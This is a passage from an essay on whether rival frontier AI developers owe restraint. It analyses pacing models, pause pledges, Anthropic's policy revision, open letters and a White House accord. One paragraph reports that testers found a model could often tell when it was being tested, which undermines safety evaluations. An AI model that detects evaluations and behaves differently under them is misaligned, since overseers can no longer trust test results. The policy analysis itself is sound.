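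Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story used to present the game when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. We can learn more from these results about the difficulty of using language models as experimental subjects than about how companies would behave.

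Neither study tests whether players will contribute to a public good by avoiding disaster. A setback harms only the player who took the risk, so choosing Safe doesn't protect the other player. The experiment with people does show that rivalry can make them careless with their own money, and that they tend to copy a careless rival. A real company also answers to investors, employees and regulators, and its decisions can endanger people outside the race.

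### What the answer depends on

Keeping AI within what safety methods can handle is the good most likely to have a threshold, but how closely this good resembles the levee depends on several facts about AI.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can have reason to pace even if the danger rises gradually. Suppose racing raises the hazard from zero by about 0.0067 each year. With the earlier numbers, this gives an effective hazard of 0.05, just enough for pacing, although the actual hazard takes about seven and a half years to reach that level. But if the firms discount the future at 25 per cent a year instead of 15, the effective hazard drops to about 0.03 and only racing is an equilibrium. With a sudden jump to 0.05, the discount rate would make no difference. Safety therefore depends much more on how patient the firms are when the threshold is gradual.

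Researchers could look for a threshold by applying the same safety methods to increasingly capable AI systems and recording how often the methods failed. A sudden rise in failures would suggest a sharp threshold, while a steady rise would suggest a graded one. These tests wouldn't be conclusive, because the failures that matter most may be too rare to show up in them. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups usually avoided the loss when they knew the threshold's location, and almost never did when they were very unsure of it.

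If safety requires every frontier developer to hold back, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that they all will is 81 per cent with two developers, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten. Only the companies that could go beyond what safety methods can handle before a pause ended count towards this number. Evidence about how quickly other companies have caught up with the leaders would help to estimate it, especially if it showed how much they relied on the leaders' published work. If catching up takes years, a few leaders could provide the good by themselves for a while.

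Outside evaluators with access to companies' internal systems could assess how visible progress is by comparing those systems with the ones the companies had released by the same date. This would give an estimate of how large a lead a company could build in secret and help show whether a company that claims to be pacing really is.

If an accident ruins only the company that caused it, preventing one is ordinary prudence, as in the laboratory race. Safety becomes a public good when an accident would harm other companies or people outside the industry. We could learn something about who bears the losses from how customers and investors respond to smaller accidents. If they move to a company's rivals, that company bears most of the commercial loss, but if they turn away from AI in general, the whole industry shares it. However, there is no record of catastrophes to learn from, and in the worst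 cases most of the loss would fall on people who were never customers or investors.

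## What competing AI developers would owe under each view

Suppose four companies lead the development of AI, and each could slow down for a year but would lose some of its market position. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable system, so one racing company is enough to keep the danger high. The chance of a catastrophe that year is 2 per cent if all four slow down and 10 per cent if any of them races. The world would lose 1,000 units of value in a catastrophe, including 20 for each company, and a company that slows down loses 1 unit.

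The figures are only illustrative, but they let us compare the five views on a single case. Restraint here is a weakest-link good, meaning that it works only if all four developers slow down. A developer that joins the other three in slowing down saves the world 80 on average, and itself 1.6. If any of the others races, the developer that slows down gives up 1 without any benefit to itself or the world.

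### One company among four

On the expected-value view, a developer's duty depends on how likely its rivals are to slow down. Suppose each rival does so independently with the same probability. The last column accounts for the common worry that slowing down while others race lets a less careful company take the lead, which raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent.

| Chance that each rival slows down | Chance that all three do | Average gain to the developer from slowing down | Average gain to the world | Average gain to the world if losing the lead adds risk |
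|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.008 | −0.99 | −0.36 | −10.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.80 | +9.0 | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | +0.17 | +57.3 | +54.6 |

Because there are only four companies, each one's restraint has a good chance of being pivotal, unlike a single vote among millions. Without the risk from losing the lead, a developer owes restraint if each rival has more than about a 23 per cent chance of slowing down. With that risk, the threshold rises to about 50 per cent. A selfish developer would want about 86 per cent before slowing down. Even a small risk from losing the lead can therefore more than double the confidence a developer needs, but the duty remains when rivals are fairly reliable.

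The duty to spend more on safety depends less on what rivals do. Suppose a developer can pay 1 to cut the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent, while other dangers leave the world a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year. The payment raises the world's overall chance of getting through the year by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth 9. On the expected-value view, the developer owes this payment even if every other developer is racing.

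If nobody owes a useless contribution, a developer can be excused from slowing down when a rival is certain to race. But this excuse is harder to establish here than in a large group. All four contributions are necessary, so none can be surplus, and the developer has to show that its restraint would be wasted. With so few companies, it also has to show that its rivals wouldn't respond to its example.

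The duty of fairness applies differently to research and restraint. A company that builds on rivals' published safety methods while keeping its own methods secret has chosen to use the benefit, so it owes a share of the work even under Rawls's narrow principle. A company that races while the others wait destroys the safe pace, so it is not exactly free riding on it. But it takes customers from the companies that held back. Because its refusal harms them, they have a stronger complaint than the six households that paid for the levee. If all four companies race, none has a duty of fairness to stop first.

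Nefsky's account gives each company a reason to slow down while it is still open whether its rivals will do the same. Kahn's duty to organise seems more demanding for four companies than for millions of citizens, because four chief executives can meet and one absence would clearly matter. If the danger were close, the companies would also owe some restraint while they organised.

On the assurance view, a developer must be willing to slow down if the others will, and must give them reason to believe that it is. A company that says it is willing but lets nobody inspect its work does not give its rivals the assurance they need. Its duty to them may therefore be to let inspectors in before it has a duty to slow down.

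### When developers create the danger

These applications treat a developer like a household deciding whether to help build a levee, even though a developer that trains a dangerous system adds to the danger and a household that keeps its money doesn't. Most people accept a duty not to expose others to serious risk without good reason, and this duty applies even if no threshold has been reached and other people don't comply. For example, a driver with faulty brakes must stay off the road even if many other cars have faulty brakes too.

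Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made a charge of this kind in September 2026. In posts quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, he accused Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a decision that raises the same concern. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't establish whether it was safe.

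A duty not to impose risk can't forbid every risk, or nobody could drive. But driving is permissible because its risks are small and its benefits are large and shared. If a developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of causing an accident that killed a million people, it would cause 1,000 deaths on average. By Aylsworth and Pham's estimate, about eight million American drivers together cause that many deaths in a year. A developer could point to benefits on a similar scale, such as cures for major diseases, but most of the people at risk have had no say in whether those benefits justify the risk.

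Against the demand that it stop alone, Anthropic argued in a policy passage quoted by PC Gamer that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". It said the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

This reply would not defeat the objection if restraint left the total risk unchanged. Parfit thought that two gunmen who fire at once both act wrongly, although neither shot makes a difference. The reply is much stronger if restraint would raise the risk to the people the duty protects. Suppose a developer's own systems carry a 2 per cent risk, and its rivals' systems would carry a 10 per cent risk without its influence. If its influence cuts the rivals' risk to 7 per cent, the total falls to about 8.9 per cent, and the people exposed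 have reason to want the developer to continue. If its influence cuts the rivals' risk only to 9 per cent, the total rises to about 10.8 per cent. So the developer's influence has to remove at least as much danger as its own systems add.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a careful company can lead its rivals to copy its methods and practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and finds that those companies then take more interest. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can influence its rivals to some extent. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic must stay in front to do good. A company is also a poor judge of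 whether it must stay in front when saying yes lets it keep its business.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not make this conditional on what rivals do. The promise therefore fits the duty not to impose risk better than it fits the argument that a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe.

### From a pledge to pause to a conditional one

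In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

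People disagree about how large a change this was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter who had pushed for the revision argued that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that the old policy read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change.

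On the assurance view, Anthropic may have owed only a conditional pledge from the start. But people who took a job there or argued for lighter regulation because they trusted the old pledge still have a complaint. Anthropic's right to revise the pledge weakens that complaint, but not by much if most readers reasonably took the pledge at face value.

The old pledge also had a practical fault. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that it had an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A pledge that applies only when a developer has a lead creates a similar incentive for the developer to understate its lead.

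A pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead can't bind all the frontier companies at once, because two companies can't both have a significant lead over each other. Such a pledge suits a leader that could stop for a while and still be first. For a joint slowdown, companies that are level with each other need to promise to pause if their rivals do.

Some company rules instead allow safeguards to be relaxed in response to a competitor. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Such a rule protects a company from being the only careful one, but it also means that one company's lapse can lead others to relax their safeguards. The rule would give more assurance if the company also promised to restore its safeguards once the competitor adopted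 them.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

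None of the letter's signatories promised to slow down, even conditionally. In its own statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but didn't explain how to recognise that point. The letter is better evidence of a duty to organise than of a duty to exercise restraint, because its signatories had taken a step towards making joint restraint possible but hadn't yet committed anyone to it.

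Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outsiders confirm it, without halting training altogether. He proposed three steps, on different conditions:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
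- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This depends on the other companies, and some of it on government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and with attention to checking compliance.

So Anthropic's unilateral step was to let others observe its pace. This is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, but it is the right kind of first move on the assurance view, because rivals can't rely on restraint that nobody can check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, which is some evidence that a leading company's example can influence a rival, at least where following it is fairly easy. Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer xAI, also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls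 For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave much of the danger if systems can do harm inside a company.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of control, under which each company will monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor assess it, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

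The accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company develops. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies do not make the accord's controls conditional on what the others do. They describe each company as responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is closer to a duty not to impose risk than to a duty to contribute to a joint effort.

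Anthropic did slow down somewhat in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to act as its developers intend). It promised to wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It also paused new frontier releases until it was better at detecting misuse, and barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work.

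Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, so the delay may have done little to slow the frontier. It could still make Anthropic's next model safer, which is enough to justify it under the duty not to impose risk, and under expected value too if the improvement outweighs the delay's downsides.

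Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and to let an expert agency extend that wait. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own and would accept a wait several times as long under a law that also bound its competitors. The assurance view recommends roughly this pattern, a small sacrifice now and a larger one once others have to make it too. A promise to wait 60 days if named rivals did the same would fit the view even better, since it could take effect before Congress acted.

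### What is missing for assurance

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha argues that companies have planned mainly to prevent disasters and have paid too little attention to how they would respond together if prevention failed. Each company has a reason to leave this preparation, like other safety work, to others.

Mengesha's remedy is a public register of plans, run by a public authority. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state what they would do in each of a list of possible emergencies, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. The authority would check these plans for gaps and overlaps, and an independent panel would choose the emergencies and set the standards for auditing. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act.

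Such a plan could also cover pacing. A company might commit to stop training more capable models within a week of evaluators finding that its safety methods had failed a stated test, provided that certain rivals had filed the same plan. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a fairly clear trigger, since it begins when a new model advances the frontier. Anthropic also promises to extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied, which leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Mengesha thinks companies resist precise triggers because vagueness gives them more freedom and bargaining power. A badly chosen trigger can also do harm, either by stopping work needlessly or by missing a real danger.

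Mengesha cites the threshold experiments as evidence that people contribute less when they are unsure how others will respond. That uncertainty is part of the explanation, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's games an uncertain threshold also made it unprofitable for selfish players to contribute even when others did. If developers are in that position, publishing their plans won't be enough. They would also need bonds, binding rules or better evidence about where the danger begins.

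Verification has made the most progress. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Such access matters because Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden development makes pacing harder to sustain. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the White House accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits without either knowing whether the other had met the same standard.

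The companies also need to settle who must take part. Six firms signed the accord, but one, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker, and no Chinese developer signed. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept advancing at the same speed, a slowdown by the Americans alone could postpone any given level of capability by no more than that lead, whether they stopped completely or worked at half speed for twice as long. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", so on his own figures an American agreement would probably fall short unless Chinese progress slowed too. Chinese progress might slow if Chinese developers depend on American chips or copy American models, and Amodei supports restrictions on both.

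A six-week delay, by contrast, might need only the leading American companies. Who must take part therefore depends on how long the slowdown lasts, and a company that insists on worldwide agreement before any delay is asking for more than a short delay requires.

Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict production, and a court might treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly in much the same way. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging". Companies can already cooperate on some standards. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Agreeing to limit speed is legally harder, and a company can't owe its rivals an agreement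 that the law forbids. It can still ask the government for permission, slow down on its own where that helps, and avoid lobbying against the rules it says it needs.

### Critics of an industry-wide slowdown

Some people doubt that the industry needs to slow down at all. A slowdown would also harm people outside the companies, since patients would wait longer for new treatments and everyone for cheaper goods. In the example with four developers, a joint slowdown saves the world 80 on average and costs the companies 4. If the loss from waiting were greater than 76, the slowdown would do more harm than good, and a duty to help produce it would be hard to defend on any of the five views.

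Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits and harms of a slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take the harm a slowdown could do seriously and conclude that the government should prepare now to pace AI, using measures that would do little damage if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated. This is a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it doesn't settle what a company should do with a dangerous model it has already built.

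Other critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check. When Anthropic first suggested a temporary slowdown in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of an expected share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

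Marcus's charge is less convincing now that Anthropic has delayed its own training, but Le Pogam's doesn't depend on motives, because a law can favour large companies even if the people who proposed it were sincere. The best protection against this is to restrict only development that goes beyond what safety methods can handle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind adds no risk by catching up, so a rule against passing the threshold would leave it free to compete. A rule that imposed the same expensive paperwork on every developer would be much harder to justify.

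Rodriguez emphasises that companies can't be expected to slow down on their own, since they can lose customers, investors and researchers with each week's delay. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests, only binding rules will make them slow down. Governments would then have the main duty to act, because only they can make such rules.

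The companies still have a duty to take safety precautions that the law doesn't yet require. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic for warning of disaster, racing ahead and then asking the government "to save us from... you". His remark is a reasonable challenge to any company that merely assumes its withdrawal would make things worse, though it is unfair to a company whose withdrawal really would.
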